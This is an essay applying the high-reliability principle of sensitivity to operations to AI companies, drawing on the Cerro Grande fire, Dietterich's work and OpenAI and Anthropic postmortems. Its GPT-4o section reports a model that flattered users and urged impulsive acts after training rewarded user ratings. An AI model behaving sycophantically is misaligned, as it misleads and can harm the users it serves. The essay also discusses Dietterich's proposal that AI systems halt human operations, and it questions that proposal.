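# Sensitivity to operations: a principle of high-reliability organizations applied to AI companies

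## What sensitivity to operations means

Sensitivity to operations means continuously paying attention to how frontline work is actually going and making small corrections. It is one of five principles that Karl Weick and Kathleen Sutcliffe, organizational theorists at the University of Michigan, drew from high-reliability organizations (HROs). An HRO runs a hazardous, complex system, such as an aircraft carrier or a nuclear power plant, with fewer serious accidents than would be expected under those conditions. Hospitals have since adopted the principles, and the computer scientist Thomas Dietterich has given this one a narrower meaning for AI.

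### The dispute behind the idea

The principle came out of an argument over whether organizations can avoid serious accidents at all. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), written after the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, the sociologist Charles Perrow argued that in some systems they cannot. He pointed to two properties. A system is interactively complex when its parts can affect one another in ways that nobody planned and that operators cannot easily follow. It is tightly coupled when one failure leads to the next so quickly that nobody has time to work out what is happening. In a system with both properties, small faults will sooner or later combine into a large accident. Perrow called such accidents "normal" because the possibility comes with the design, not because they are frequent. Extra safeguards do not remove that possibility, because each one adds complexity. At Chernobyl,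 for example, tests of a new safety system helped produce the meltdown.

In 1984, according to Flight Safety Australia's *Safety in mind*, three Berkeley researchers began to study organizations that did hazardous work every day and had few accidents. They were the political scientist Todd La Porte, the psychologist Karlene Roberts and the physicist Gene Rochlin. *Advancing Organizational Reliability*, Roberts's short history of the field, lists the original three organizations: the US Navy's Nimitz-class aircraft carriers, the federal air traffic control system, and the Diablo Canyon nuclear plant in California. The project began with a one-day workshop aboard the USS Carl Vinson, where managers from all three felt that they faced the same challenges.

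The carriers were the hardest case for Perrow. Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts (1987), in *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization*, described a ship that replaces almost its entire crew about every forty months and still lands jets on a short, moving runway. For every landing, separate teams must set four engines to suit the speed and weight of the incoming aircraft, so that the cables on the deck stop it safely. By April 1987 the USS Enterprise had made 250,000 such landings, or about a million settings, and no recorded setting error had led to the loss of an aircraft. Rochlin and colleagues credit overlapping checks and constant talk. As many as a dozen people around the ship may listen in on the settings. Experienced crew members listen for departures from the routine rather than following every word, and they react almost at once.

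This does not quite refute Perrow. Leveson, Dulac and colleagues (2009), in *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, argue that air traffic control is safe because its designers deliberately made it loosely coupled, splitting the sky into sectors and keeping wide gaps between aircraft so that controllers have time to fix mistakes. Aircraft carriers also had slack in peacetime, when the Berkeley group was aboard, because crews could delay or divert aircraft. So these may not be the tightly coupled systems that Perrow had in mind. Leveson and colleagues also criticize Perrow's classification for putting nuclear weapons among the riskiest systems, even though none has ever detonated by accident.

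Roberts also concedes that most HRO research begins by picking organizations that the researchers already think are, or should be, reliable. Such research can describe what successful organizations do, but it cannot show that another organization would succeed by doing the same. The five principles come from this research and have the same weakness.

### The five principles

Weick joined the Berkeley researchers early on. In 1999 he, Sutcliffe and David Obstfeld published a paper that moved the discussion from how these organizations are structured to what their people pay attention to. Weick and Sutcliffe then turned it into a book for managers, *Managing the Unexpected*, which came out in 2001, with new editions in 2007 and 2015. The book's five principles are:

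- **Preoccupation with failure:** treat any lapse as a sign that something may be wrong with the wider system.
- **Reluctance to simplify:** distrust the easy explanation, especially when an event looks familiar.
- **Sensitivity to operations:** know how the frontline work is going now, and keep adjusting it.
- **Commitment to resilience:** keep errors small, and be able to improvise and recover when something goes wrong anyway.
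- **Deference to expertise:** let decisions move to whoever knows most about the problem, whatever that person's rank.

*Organizing for High Reliability*, Psych Safety's summary of the paper, notes that the last of these had a more awkward name in 1999, "underspecification of structures". Sensitivity to operations has kept its name.

### Notice, report, combine, correct

In *Managing the Unexpected*, Weick and Sutcliffe (2007) claim that people with good situational awareness can make continuous adjustments that stop errors from accumulating. Situational awareness is a current, shared understanding of what a system is doing, why, and what it will do next. Weick and Sutcliffe's account amounts to a loop of four steps, though they don't number them, and the loop stops if any step fails. People doing the work notice a deviation. They report it. Someone combines the reports into a current picture.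 Someone with authority and resources then makes a small correction, which changes the work, and the loop starts again.

Noticing depends on being close to the work. The philosopher Daniel Little, in *High reliability organizations* (2019), reads the principle as a remedy for distant management, and gives the example of Boeing, which moved its headquarters to Chicago, far from its engineers and factories around Seattle. People of any rank can be close to the work, though. *Principle 3*, the 2015 edition's chapter on the subject, places the front line at all levels of an organization. One of its examples is a chief surgeon who tells a rattled resident to put a finger on a bleeding vessel instead of hunting for an instrument. On this view, the front line is wherever the work is done and its effects first show, so an executive negotiating a contract is on it too and can miss things there just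 as a deckhand can.

A deviation that one person has noticed is of little use until that person speaks up. Weick and Sutcliffe write that when people keep quiet out of fear, the system lacks information it needs. Silence from ignorance or indifference has the same effect, because managers cannot build a picture of operations from symptoms that nobody reports to them. Aircraft carriers show one way to address this problem. Rochlin and colleagues found that even the lowest-ranking sailor on a flight deck has the right and the duty to halt flight operations on seeing a danger. Superiors may later review and even criticize the decision, but they do not punish a sailor for being wrong, and they often publicly congratulate one for being right.

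Someone then has to put the reports together. Traficom's *Organizing for Reliable Work*, a summary that the Finnish transport agency adapted from the 2001 book, divides this task into seeing what is happening, understanding what it means and projecting what will happen next. People usually fail at this by relying on plans, because a plan gives them a ready-made picture and they fit new events into it. In a short article also called *Managing the Unexpected*, Weick and Sutcliffe complain that companies with a prepared response try to make the problem fit the solution. A plan also leaves out whatever has changed since it was written.

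Correction is the step that costs money, and it is where good information is most often wasted. A weak signal is an early, ambiguous sign of trouble that is easy to explain away. People naturally respond weakly to one, but Weick and Sutcliffe want a strong response, since small problems are hard to spot but cheap to fix. This is difficult for whoever holds the budget, because they must release people or equipment for a problem that may turn out to be nothing, and budget rules commonly require proof of an emergency first. Little observes that Weick and Sutcliffe do not give much prominence to the priority that top management puts on safety, which has to compete with cost and profit. This is a gap, because noticing a problem at the front line achieves nothing if nobody above will pay to correct it.

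### The Cerro Grande fire

Weick and Sutcliffe's main illustration in the 2007 edition is a case in which the loop failed. On the evening of May 4, 2000, firefighters at Bandelier National Monument in New Mexico lit a prescribed fire, a deliberate burn to clear dead wood and grass that could fuel a wildfire. They began with a blackline, a narrow burnt strip around the edge that keeps the main burn from spreading. The inner edge of the strip proved hard to put out, which suggested a more active fire than the plan assumed. The burn boss, Mike Powell, decided to let that edge burn. Around midnight he judged that one of his crews was too exhausted to work safely and sent it down the mountain with five other firefighters. Six people stayed to contain the fire.

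In Weick and Sutcliffe's account, Powell called the regional dispatch center in Santa Fe at 3 a.m. and asked for a fresh crew of twenty by 7 a.m. The dispatcher said he could not approve this and would have to ask his supervisor, who came in at 7. Paul Gleason, a renowned firefighter who was there as an observer, returned at 6 to find that the fire was moving faster than expected and no help had been ordered. When Powell reached dispatch again at 7:30, the dispatcher asked whether he was declaring an escaped fire. Powell said no, he was trying to prevent one. The dispatcher replied that he could not release a crew until Powell declared an escape.

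The two sides then haggled over who would pay. The fresh crew arrived at 11, two hours later than promised, and the helicopter came without its water bucket. By then the firefighters on the mountain had been working for close to thirty hours. At 1 p.m. the fire crossed its boundary and officials declared it a wildfire. On Sunday, winds of up to 50 miles per hour drove it toward Los Alamos. It destroyed 235 homes and 39 buildings of the national laboratory there, forced 18,000 people to leave and did about $1 billion of damage.

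The people on the fire saw the trouble, but the organization around them still failed to act. Weick and Sutcliffe blame the budget system, which they call "insensitive to operations". Gleason's verdict was "This is fire! Do the money thing later." GAO's *Fire Management* (2000), testimony to Congress by the federal audit office, explains the deadlock. The Park Service, which ran the burn, believed the backup crews named in its plan would come on request, but the Forest Service's dispatcher believed they could come only once a prescribed fire had become a wildfire. The first help arrived between seven and nine hours after the first request, and it came that soon only because the dispatcher got around the policy and diverted a crew from another fire.

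The money problem may not have existed. Around 6 a.m., staff at park headquarters reviewed the orders, agreed that funds were limited, and settled on one load of fire retardant, one crew and one helicopter. 100 Fires Project's *Cerro Grande Fire* (2023) records that investigators later found no funding limit on the burn. The staff's mistaken belief about the budget limited the order just as a real shortage would have.

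The National Park Service's *Cerro Grande Prescribed Fire* (2001), the report of its Board of Inquiry, puts the night call at 3:17 a.m. and notes that its content is disputed. Powell said that he had tried to order a crew. The dispatcher said that Powell had reported on the fire's progress and mentioned that he would order one in the morning. The Board found that Powell conveyed no sense of urgency and that he alone knew the request was unfilled, while everyone else on the burn assumed that a crew was on its way. If the Board is right, the loop had already failed at the reporting and combining steps, some hours before the argument over the rule. That does not excuse the rule, because even in the Board's chronology, the supervising dispatcher told the park that morning that it had to convert the burn to a wildfire to get the resources.

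The burn's difficulty rating was also wrong. Powell had worked it out with a Park Service guide from the internet, which gave the scoring scale as 1, 2, 3 instead of 1, 3, 5. Five federal agencies had access to the page and nobody caught the mistake. The burn scored 87, or low to moderate, when the correct scale would have given 137, or moderate to high. The Board thought that a higher rating would probably have put more people, and more skilled ones, on the mountain. It also thought that the staff should have rated the burn again on the day, though no policy required it. The crew had fresh evidence that the fire was difficult, but the plan still based the number of people on the mountain on a score from weeks earlier.

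Weick and Sutcliffe make the effect of the late crew sound more certain than it is. The first federal investigation concluded that the delay had not affected the fire's escape. The Board disagreed, because rested firefighters might have held the fire inside its first section. But the Board also thought that Sunday's run toward the town most plausibly began on the west side, where crews had been lighting fires to contain the blaze. GAO said only that the fire might never have gotten out of control if the agencies had settled the backup rule beforehand. The case is strong evidence of how the loop breaks, but it does not prove that one phone call cost $1 billion.

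### Two neighboring principles

Sensitivity to operations is easy to confuse with preoccupation with failure, since both involve watching for small signs. Preoccupation with failure is a search for faults, including past faults and faults in other people's work. In the two weeks before the Cerro Grande burn, four other prescribed fires had escaped nearby, and a planner preoccupied with failure would have asked what those escapes implied for this one. Sensitivity to operations is attention to how the work is going at this moment, whether or not anything is wrong. An organization can study its past accidents and still not know that half of tonight's crew has gone home. Weick and Sutcliffe were unsure whether the Santa Fe dispatcher knew this about the Cerro Grande crew.

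Deference to expertise is about who decides. A sailor who sees a loose tool on the flight deck is being sensitive to operations, and the rule that lets that sailor stop the aircraft is an example of deference to expertise. The correction step needs both. At 3 a.m., the dispatcher waited for a supervisor even though the person who understood the fire was already on the phone. Weick and Sutcliffe count this as deference to authority.

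The two can also conflict. Gleason was a legend among firefighters, and Weick and Sutcliffe raise the possibility, which they consider remote, that his presence made the others less watchful because they assumed he would have noticed anything wrong.

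## Dietterich's translation of the principle to AI

In AIhub's *Robust human organizations* (2019), Thomas Dietterich, a machine-learning researcher at Oregon State University, traces his interest in high-reliability organizations (HROs) to *Army of None*, Paul Scharre's 2018 book on autonomous weapons. Scharre describes how the USS Vincennes, a cruiser with an automated defense system called Aegis, shot down an Iranian airliner and killed everyone aboard. The US Navy then overhauled its training of Aegis crews and adopted many HRO practices. Scharre suggests that only an HRO can safely use such a weapon.

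In *Robust Artificial Intelligence and Robust Human Organizations*, Dietterich (2018) extended that condition to every high-risk use of AI, holding that the people and the AI system together must work as an HRO. He posted the short note online in November 2018, and *Frontiers of Computer Science* published it in its January 2019 issue.

### A small group that looks for other causes

Dietterich describes sensitivity to operations more narrowly than Weick and Sutcliffe do. He writes that an HRO always has a small group of people with deep situational awareness who constantly check whether the system's behavior follows from its known inputs or whether "other forces" might be affecting it. At Cerro Grande, such a group would have asked why the inner edge of the burnt strip would not go out, and whether the conditions in the plan could explain it.

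Weick and Sutcliffe place the front line at every level of an organization, so noticing problems is everyone's job. Giving the job to a small group lets a manager staff it and an engineer try to turn its check into a calculation. But the group knows only what reaches it, and it mainly does the combining in the loop of noticing, reporting, combining and correcting.

Dietterich keeps the other steps but lists them under a different principle, now called deference to expertise. Under that principle, anyone can raise an alarm and halt operations, news of an anomaly spreads through the whole organization, and management is always available, which would have helped the dispatcher at Cerro Grande. A company that adopted only his definition of sensitivity to operations would have a watch room, but nobody would be required to report problems to it.

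Dietterich is concerned with the organization that uses the AI system, such as a police force or a navy. He advises developers on what to build but does not ask whether they are highly reliable organizations themselves. Applying the principle to AI companies therefore extends his argument. The extension is small when a company runs its own model as a service, because the company is then both developer and user. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) extends HRO ideas further, to AI safety research, and calls for specific documentation, adversarial testing and several layers of safety checks.

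### The three lessons

Dietterich's first lesson is that engineers should treat people and AI systems as one team and design that team to be highly reliable. The AI system should watch its own behavior, the people and the surroundings for anomalies, near misses and side effects. It should also model its own strengths and those of each operator, so that it can send a problem to the right person. The people must be able to understand the system and predict what it will do.

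Dietterich's slides for a later talk, *What High-Reliability Human Organizations can Teach Us about Robust Artificial Intelligence*, give the collision of the USS John S. McCain as a failure of this kind. The crew thought one slider controlled both engines when it controlled only one, and the ship turned into the path of another vessel. Dietterich also complains of autopilots that raise hundreds of unimportant alarms, so showing a crew more information does not always help. He wants AI systems to reason about what their users already know and to communicate accordingly.

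The second lesson is not to deploy AI where the surrounding organization cannot achieve high reliability. Dietterich's example is face recognition by the South Wales Police, who published results from 15 public events. The system found 234 people with outstanding arrest warrants and raised 2,451 false alarms, which Dietterich calls "a false alarm rate of 91.3%".

That percentage is the share of alarms that were false, 2,451 out of 2,685. It is not the share of innocent people whom the system flagged, which depends on how many faces the cameras scanned, a number he does not give. If they had scanned a hypothetical 500,000 innocent faces, the system would have flagged about 0.5% of them. Even with an error rate that low, most alarms can be false because wanted people are rare in a crowd. The figures also leave out the wanted people whom the system missed.

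For the second lesson, the share of false alarms matters less than how people respond to each alarm. The South Wales figures come to about 179 alarms per event, of which about 16 were correct. Staff with time to compare photographs could plausibly handle that. Dietterich says he does not know the force's procedures, but he can imagine reliable ones in which people check every alarm and continuously vet the warrant list. AIhub's version adds backup methods for known weaknesses of the software, such as its handling of dark skin. Dietterich then considers face recognition in police body cameras. An officer facing someone who may be armed has no time to check an alarm, and Dietterich cannot think of an organizational design that would fix this.

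The example illustrates the lesson well, but it does not show that South Wales was reliable. It also covers only the easy case, in which no design would work. Dietterich ends the note with a much stricter rule: only organizations that maintain high reliability should deploy AI. To apply it, somebody would have to certify an organization as reliable in advance, and HRO research offers no proven way to do that.

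Dietterich's third lesson is that AI systems should watch the human team for problems such as overconfidence, complacency and hubris, and should have the power to halt operations. AIhub's version compares this to the right of any human member of an HRO to stop the work. But when a sailor stops flight operations over a loose tool, other people can look at the tool, and nobody can check a finding of hubris that quickly. If serious complacency is rare, most of these alarms could be false, as they were in South Wales. People who know that a machine is scoring their attitude may also become less willing to admit mistakes, which would damage the reporting that the principle needs.

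Stopping can also be dangerous, for instance in the middle of a flight. In his slides, Dietterich deals with this by having the AI system abort the mission and switch to a safe backup plan. But he also gives the final decision to the person with the most relevant expertise, and he does not explain what should happen if that person disagrees with the halt.

### Measuring surprise

The slides also contain an algorithm for situational awareness. It separates the state of a system, which nobody can see directly, from the observations that sensors provide. It runs in a cycle:

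1. Start with a probability for each possible state, P(s).
2. Take an observation o and update the probabilities: P(s|o) ∝ P(o|s) P(s). In words, multiply each state's probability by how likely the observation would be in that state, then rescale the results so that they add up to 1.
3. Choose an action, and use a model of how the system changes to predict the next state and the next observation.
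4. When the next observation arrives, score its surprise as −log P(next observation | past observation, action). An observation that was certain to happen scores 0, and less likely ones score higher.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a pump has a 0.01 chance of being faulty. A warning reading has a probability of 0.02 if the pump is normal and 0.7 if it is faulty. Before any reading, the chance of a warning is 0.99 × 0.02 + 0.01 × 0.7 = 0.0268. If a warning appears, its surprise is −ln 0.0268, or 3.62, compared with 0.03 for a normal reading. The probability of a fault rises to 0.007 / 0.0268, or 0.26. The pump is still probably fine because faults are rare, just as most alarms in South Wales were false because real matches were rare.

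Now suppose a second warning appears and the pump's condition has not changed. The model now gives a warning a probability of 0.198, so the surprise is only 1.62, but the probability of a fault rises to 0.93. An operator who watched only the surprise score would see it fall and relax, even though a fault had become more likely.

The bigger weakness is that the true cause may not be on the list of states. Suppose the pump is fine but a damaged wire makes the sensor show a warning every time. The model has only two states, normal and faulty, so a third warning raises the probability of a fault to 0.998 and lowers the surprise to 0.43. With further warnings, the surprise settles near 0.36. The calculation now gives the wrong cause a probability of almost 1, and the low surprise makes the model look accurate. A sensor stuck on "normal" is worse, because the surprise never rises above 0.03, whatever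 happens to the pump.

An engineer could add a damaged wire as a third state, but that only helps with causes that somebody has thought of. Dietterich describes the possible causes as an "open-ended space of hypotheses", which includes unknown outside agents, failed sensors and changes to the system itself, such as a broken pipe. In his example, software can report that a credit card payment is unusually large for a customer, but the explanation may be that the customer has just bought a house and needs furniture.

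Diagnosis works better when there are few possible causes. Dietterich describes a network of more than 500 automated weather stations in East and West Africa. An unlikely combination of temperature and humidity suggests that a sensor is broken but doesn't show which one. His method also compares each sensor with its own recent readings and with neighboring stations, then works out which set of broken sensors would best explain all the odd results.

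Detecting near misses requires a different calculation, because an event can go as predicted and still come close to disaster. Dietterich's test is to change an earlier state or action slightly and work out what would have followed. If the outcome would have been much worse, the event was a near miss. Two aircraft that pass each other safely may produce no surprise, even though a two-second delay would have made them collide. The test requires a causal model, and Dietterich describes the problem as under-studied.

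### The grades of 2019

Dietterich graded the AI methods of the time on four tasks, first for AI systems working alone and then for teams of people and AI.

| Task | AI alone | Human-AI team |
|---|---|---|
| Maintain situational awareness | A | C |
| Detect anomalies and near misses | B | C |
| Explain anomalies and near misses | D | D |
| Improvise solutions | F | D |

The slides are undated, but Dietterich's *Talks by Thomas G. Dietterich* lists the talk as given in Canberra on August 26, 2019. *Editorial to “Decision theory and the future of AI”* (Liu, Hartmann and Price, 2021) places that year's conference at the Australian National University.

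The A that AI got for awareness covers only estimating which of the known states a system is in, as in the pump example. Dietterich's definition of sensitivity to operations also requires a check for other forces, which is part of explaining anomalies, where AI got a D. Adding people lowers the grade for awareness to C, but it raises the grade for improvisation, because people can think of solutions that the system's model does not contain. Dietterich blames the lower awareness grade on poor interfaces and poor communication.

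These are one expert's opinions. Dietterich (2021), in *(Some) Steps Toward Trustworthy Machine Learning*, repeated them unchanged and added that people must know which version of an AI system they are using and when its developers last updated it. Both talks came before today's AI agents. A language model can now generate possible causes that no engineer listed in advance, so the D and the F are probably out of date, although somebody still has to check whether a possible cause is the real one.

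Dietterich has since widened his focus from the team to its management. According to LISA's announcement of a later talk, *Can We Make Machine Learning Safe for Safety-Critical Systems?*, he adopts the view that safety is a matter of continuous control, which comes from Nancy Leveson, the critic of HRO research discussed earlier. On this view, budget cuts and staff turnover can disturb a system just as new hazards can. He asks whether AI could help an organization manage such disturbances, a question closer to what went wrong at Cerro Grande than anything in the 2018 note.

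### Building the principle into AI agents

More recent work tries to build HRO principles into AI agents themselves. Xian, Gabison and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable agent engineering should integrate machine-compatible organizational principles*, define sensitivity to operations much as Weick and Sutcliffe do, as awareness of frontline activities. For agents that write software, they propose that several agents examine the critical parts of the code, perhaps by debating it, and then judge its quality. This is a sensible way to review code, but it only inspects the product and would not reveal that the program had started to misbehave in use. Xian and colleagues come closer to the principle when they discuss maintenance, which they say includes watching for faulty reasoning and covert actions. They warn that this monitoring takes more resources as the system grows.

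*The Six Sigma Agent* (Patel, Surendira and colleagues, 2026) describes a design from the software vendor Lyzr that splits a task into small steps, gives each step to several language models and takes a majority vote. Patel and colleagues equate sensitivity to operations with the "world state manager", the part that stores each winning answer with details such as the number of votes and the time taken. Later steps receive these answers as "verified facts".

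An accurate record of the task is useful, but it is not sensitivity to operations. The record contains what the agents agreed on, and they can all make the same mistake. In one of the vendor's examples, the system checks an invoice for $47,832.15 against a contract and finds an overcharge of $234.18. If the contract were outdated, every agent could agree on the same wrong amount, and the system would store it as verified. Patel and colleagues acknowledge that voting cannot correct errors that all the agents share.

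Such errors also undermine the paper's main result of 3.4 errors per million actions, because the appendix derives it from a formula that assumes independent errors. Patel and colleagues give a separate formula for correlated errors. With their figures of a 5% error rate per agent and a correlation of 0.08 between different families of models, that formula yields about 4,000 errors per million actions, no matter how many agents vote.

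The vendor's design comes closest to the principle when the agents disagree. In a customer support case, they split three to two on whether a security problem was critical. The system requested more votes, and the disagreement prompted a review by human security staff. This is a strong response to a weak signal, although it depends on at least one agent detecting the problem.

People watching an agent also need to know what its normal behavior looks like. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) proposes measuring several qualities, including whether an agent behaves the same way under the same conditions, whether its failures are predictable and how much harm they can do. Operators could use measurements like these to estimate the probabilities in Dietterich's surprise score. They can learn very little from an unusual result if the agent handles the same request differently every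 day.

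## What AI companies noticed and missed in their own products

A language model's answers vary even when nothing is wrong, so an AI company can easily mistake a fault for normal variation. OpenAI and Anthropic have both published accounts of incidents in which their products got worse and they were slow to notice or act. Neither company describes these incidents in HRO terms, so sorting them by the four steps of noticing, reporting, combining and correcting is an interpretation.

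### OpenAI's flattering update

On April 24, 2025, OpenAI began releasing a new version of GPT-4o, a model in its chatbot ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the company came to release it.

Before the launch, OpenAI ran offline evaluations, which test a model on a fixed set of tasks, and the results generally looked good. It also ran an A/B test, in which a small number of users got the new version while others kept the old one. The users who tried it seemed to like it. Experienced staff also spent time talking to the model, which OpenAI informally calls a "vibe check". Some said its behavior "felt" slightly off, but nobody explicitly reported sycophancy, and some testers were more concerned about a change in tone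 and style. OpenAI launched the new version despite these doubts because the test results were good.

The testers had noticed something and reported it, but OpenAI failed when it weighed their reports against the other evidence. It let the A/B test outweigh their doubt, which the test could not resolve because it relied on measures such as thumbs-up ratings. People often like being flattered, so a more flattering model could be expected to pass. The update had also added users' ratings as an extra reward in training, which OpenAI believes helped weaken the main reward that had been holding sycophancy in check. OpenAI had trained the model partly to earn high ratings, and it then took high ratings as a sign that the training had gone well.

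OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, but none of its pre-launch evaluations measured it. Engineers had tested the update's components separately, including the new reward and changes to how the model used its memory of a user, and each had looked beneficial. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they may have caused the sycophancy, which is the kind of unplanned interaction Perrow warned about.

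The feedback loop worked much faster after the launch. OpenAI completed the rollout on Friday, April 25, and by Sunday its staff could see from user feedback and internal signals that something was wrong. That night they changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before each conversation, to reduce the harm. On Monday, April 28, four days after the rollout began, they started restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Unlike the crew at Cerro Grande, OpenAI still had the old version to return to and needed nobody else's permission to do so.

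OpenAI then promised to block launches over behavior problems, even when the evidence is qualitative and A/B tests look good. It also said it would add evaluations for sycophancy and, in some cases, let volunteers try a model before its release. The promise to block launches gives weight to testers' judgment, but its value depends on how often the testers are right. OpenAI does not say how many harmless updates had also felt slightly off to somebody. If most had, letting a single doubt stop a launch would block most of them. The company could find out by recording testers' doubts before each launch and comparing them with what happened afterwards.

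### Anthropic's three bugs in 2025

In August and early September 2025, users of Anthropic's Claude models complained that the answers had become worse. The cause was three separate bugs in the systems that run the models. *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025), an unofficial summary of Sam McAllister's account for Anthropic, dates the first bug to August 5, when a routing error began sending about 0.8% of Claude Sonnet 4 requests to servers meant for an upcoming version that could take in much longer texts. The share rose sharply after engineers made a routine change on August 29 to how they spread requests across servers. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) puts it at 16% in the worst hour, on August 31.

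The other two bugs arrived on August 25 and 26. One put Thai or Chinese characters in English answers and errors in code. The other involved a compiler, the software that translates a program into instructions for a chip, and could remove the most likely next word from the model's options. Engineers had unknowingly hidden this fault since December 2024 with a workaround for a related problem. They removed the workaround on August 26 because they believed they had fixed the underlying cause. The bug was also hard to reproduce because the same prompt could work once and fail the next time, and turning on debugging tools could change the result.

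Users noticed the decline in Claude's answers before Anthropic's own checks detected it. The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop* reports that by late August, developers were widely sharing examples of bad answers on Reddit, X and YouTube. Anthropic, as quoted by the programmer Simon Willison (2025), says its evaluations did not capture the decline, partly because "Claude often recovers well from isolated mistakes". A test that scores only the final result can give full marks to a model that makes mistakes and then corrects them, but a user who sees the mistakes and has to wait for the corrections will judge it less favorably.

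The reports were public, but Anthropic had no clear way to match them to recent changes in its systems. When complaints jumped on August 29, staff did not immediately connect them with that day's routing change. The bugs also produced different symptoms at different rates on different types of hardware, so the reports would have seemed contradictory to anyone looking for a single cause. The company had missed the problems internally and then failed to piece together what people outside had noticed. The fixes came comparatively quickly. Engineers rolled back the change behind the stray characters on September 2 and fixed the routing error on September 4, thirty days after it began.

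Privacy made it harder to put the evidence together. Anthropic's controls limit how and when engineers can read users' conversations, especially those that users have not submitted as feedback, so engineers often could not examine the bad answers that would have helped them find the bugs. HRO research offers little guidance on this. On an aircraft carrier, a dozen people can listen in on the engine settings because nobody on the deck has a right to keep them private. An AI company's front line includes millions of conversations in which users have a reasonable claim to privacy, and better awareness is not a good enough reason to let staff read them all. Anthropic chose to build better tools for investigating the reports that users volunteer. That respects users' choices, but it leaves the company dependent on people who notice a fault and report it. In *Model output quality* (2025), its public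 notice about the incident, the company thanked users for detailed reports that helped it isolate the bugs.

Anthropic also promised more sensitive evaluations, run continuously on the systems that serve real users. Not everyone thought this was the right lesson. InfoQ quotes Mike Hearn, a commenter on Hacker News, who was struck by an apparent lack of unit tests, which automatically check individual pieces of code. Philipp Schmid of Google DeepMind wondered whether running the same models on three kinds of hardware was worth the trouble. Schmid's point is closer to Perrow's, since a simpler system would need less monitoring.

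### Why averages hide local faults

A calculation shows why the first bug was so hard to see at 0.8%. Suppose that Claude normally succeeds at 80% of requests, and that a request sent to the wrong server is 20 percentage points less likely to succeed. Both numbers are invented. A statistical rule of thumb says how many requests an engineer must check before and after a change to detect a fall in the success rate:

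n ≈ 16p(1 − p)/δ²

Here n is the number of requests in each group, p is the normal success rate and δ is the fall in the group's average. The 16 gives an 80% chance of detecting a fall of that size, with a 5% risk of a false alarm if nothing has changed.

If 0.8% of requests are affected, the overall average falls by only 0.008 × 0.2 = 0.0016, from 80% to 79.84%. The formula gives 16 × 0.8 × 0.2 / 0.0016², or 1,000,000 requests.

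| What the engineer compares | Fall in the average | Requests needed per group |
|---|---|---|
| All requests, 0.8% affected | 0.16 points | 1,000,000 |
| All requests, 16% affected | 3.2 points | 2,500 |
| Only requests to the affected servers | 20 points | 64 |

Because the formula squares δ, a fault that affects a tenth as many requests takes a hundred times as many observations to detect. A large AI company easily receives a million requests, but a person or a program has to judge whether each one succeeded. The average also changes for harmless reasons, such as users bringing different work on weekends, and these changes could easily exceed 0.16 points.

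Comparing servers separately takes far fewer requests. With 100 groups of servers and a 5% risk of a false alarm for each, about five healthy groups would look faulty at every check. A stricter threshold can reduce the risk of any false alarm across all 100 groups to about 5%, but it raises the requirement from 64 requests per group to roughly 150, still far below a million. Choosing the right groups in advance is harder, because a fault may depend on the type of chip, the version of the program or the length of the conversation instead of the server.

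Averages over requests can also understate how many people a fault reaches. Anthropic's routing was "sticky", so once a request had gone to the wrong server, the user's next messages were likely to go there too. About 30% of the users of Claude Code, Anthropic's AI agent for programming, had at least one message sent to the wrong server. Some of them would have had repeated problems while colleagues using the same model saw nothing wrong. Availability figures can also hide such differences. OpenAI's *6.1 Sol Degraded Model Performance* (2026), a notice on its status page, warns that the company reports availability as an aggregate and that individual customers' experience may differ.

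Breaking data down by group can reveal a problem that looks minor overall. After GPT-5.1 launched in November 2025, users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, and OpenAI began to check its verbal habits. A safety researcher who had run into a few uses of "goblin" and "gremlin" asked colleagues to include those words. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that use of "goblin" had risen by 175%, but the overall level did not look alarming. Months later, with GPT-5.4, staff broke the numbers down by the personality users had selected. The "Nerdy" personality produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of the uses of "goblin". It used the word about 78 times as often per response as the rest of ChatGPT.

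The breakdown led OpenAI to a training reward that favored metaphors involving creatures. By then, it had already started training GPT-5.5, which developed the same tendency, and staff had to add an instruction to OpenAI's coding agent to suppress it. One person had noticed a weak signal and reported it, and colleagues had measured it, yet the correction still came too late for the next model. Goblins are harmless, but the same sequence would be worrying with a more serious fault.

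### Claude Code in 2026

Anthropic received another run of complaints in the spring of 2026, this time about Claude Code. *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, the company's April 23 postmortem, traces them to three changes.

| Change | In effect | Days | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default reasoning effort cut from high to medium | March 4 to April 7 | 34 | Users found Claude Code less intelligent |
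| Older reasoning cleared from idle sessions | March 26 to April 10 | 15 | Claude became forgetful and repetitive |
| Instruction to keep messages short | April 16 to April 20 | 4 | The quality of its code fell |

Anthropic made the first change deliberately. At high effort, Claude sometimes thought for so long that the program seemed frozen, and internal tests suggested that medium effort was much faster and only slightly less intelligent. Users soon objected. Anthropic responded by making the setting easier to find, with notices at startup and a new selector, but most people kept the medium default. The company restored the high default only after more complaints. For much of those 34 days, it had the information it needed but made the wrong correction, changing how the program presented the setting when users wanted a different default.

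Anthropic failed to notice a bug in the second change. When a user returned after more than an hour, the program was supposed to clear Claude's old reasoning once, to make resuming cheaper. Instead, it cleared the reasoning again at every turn, so Claude kept working while losing track of why it had made earlier decisions. The bug got past human and automated code reviews, several kinds of tests and employees' own use of the product. It occurred only in sessions that had sat idle, and two unrelated experiments made it harder to reproduce. One ran only inside Anthropic, and the other changed how the program displayed Claude's reasoning and happened to suppress the bug in most command-line sessions.

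Users had also complained that they were reaching their usage limits too quickly. Anthropic believes the same bug was responsible, because each request with missing reasoning forced the system to process text that it would otherwise have stored. The two complaints looked unrelated but probably had the same cause, whereas a single general complaint the previous summer had three separate causes.

The short-message instruction, which told Claude to use no more than 25 words between actions and, in most cases, no more than 100 in a final answer, passed several weeks of internal testing. Anthropic found the harm only when it removed lines of the system prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations, one of which showed a 3% drop. If that means three percentage points, detecting it reliably would take about 2,800 tasks per group, based on the formula above and the same invented 80% success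 rate, so a small set of tests could easily miss it.

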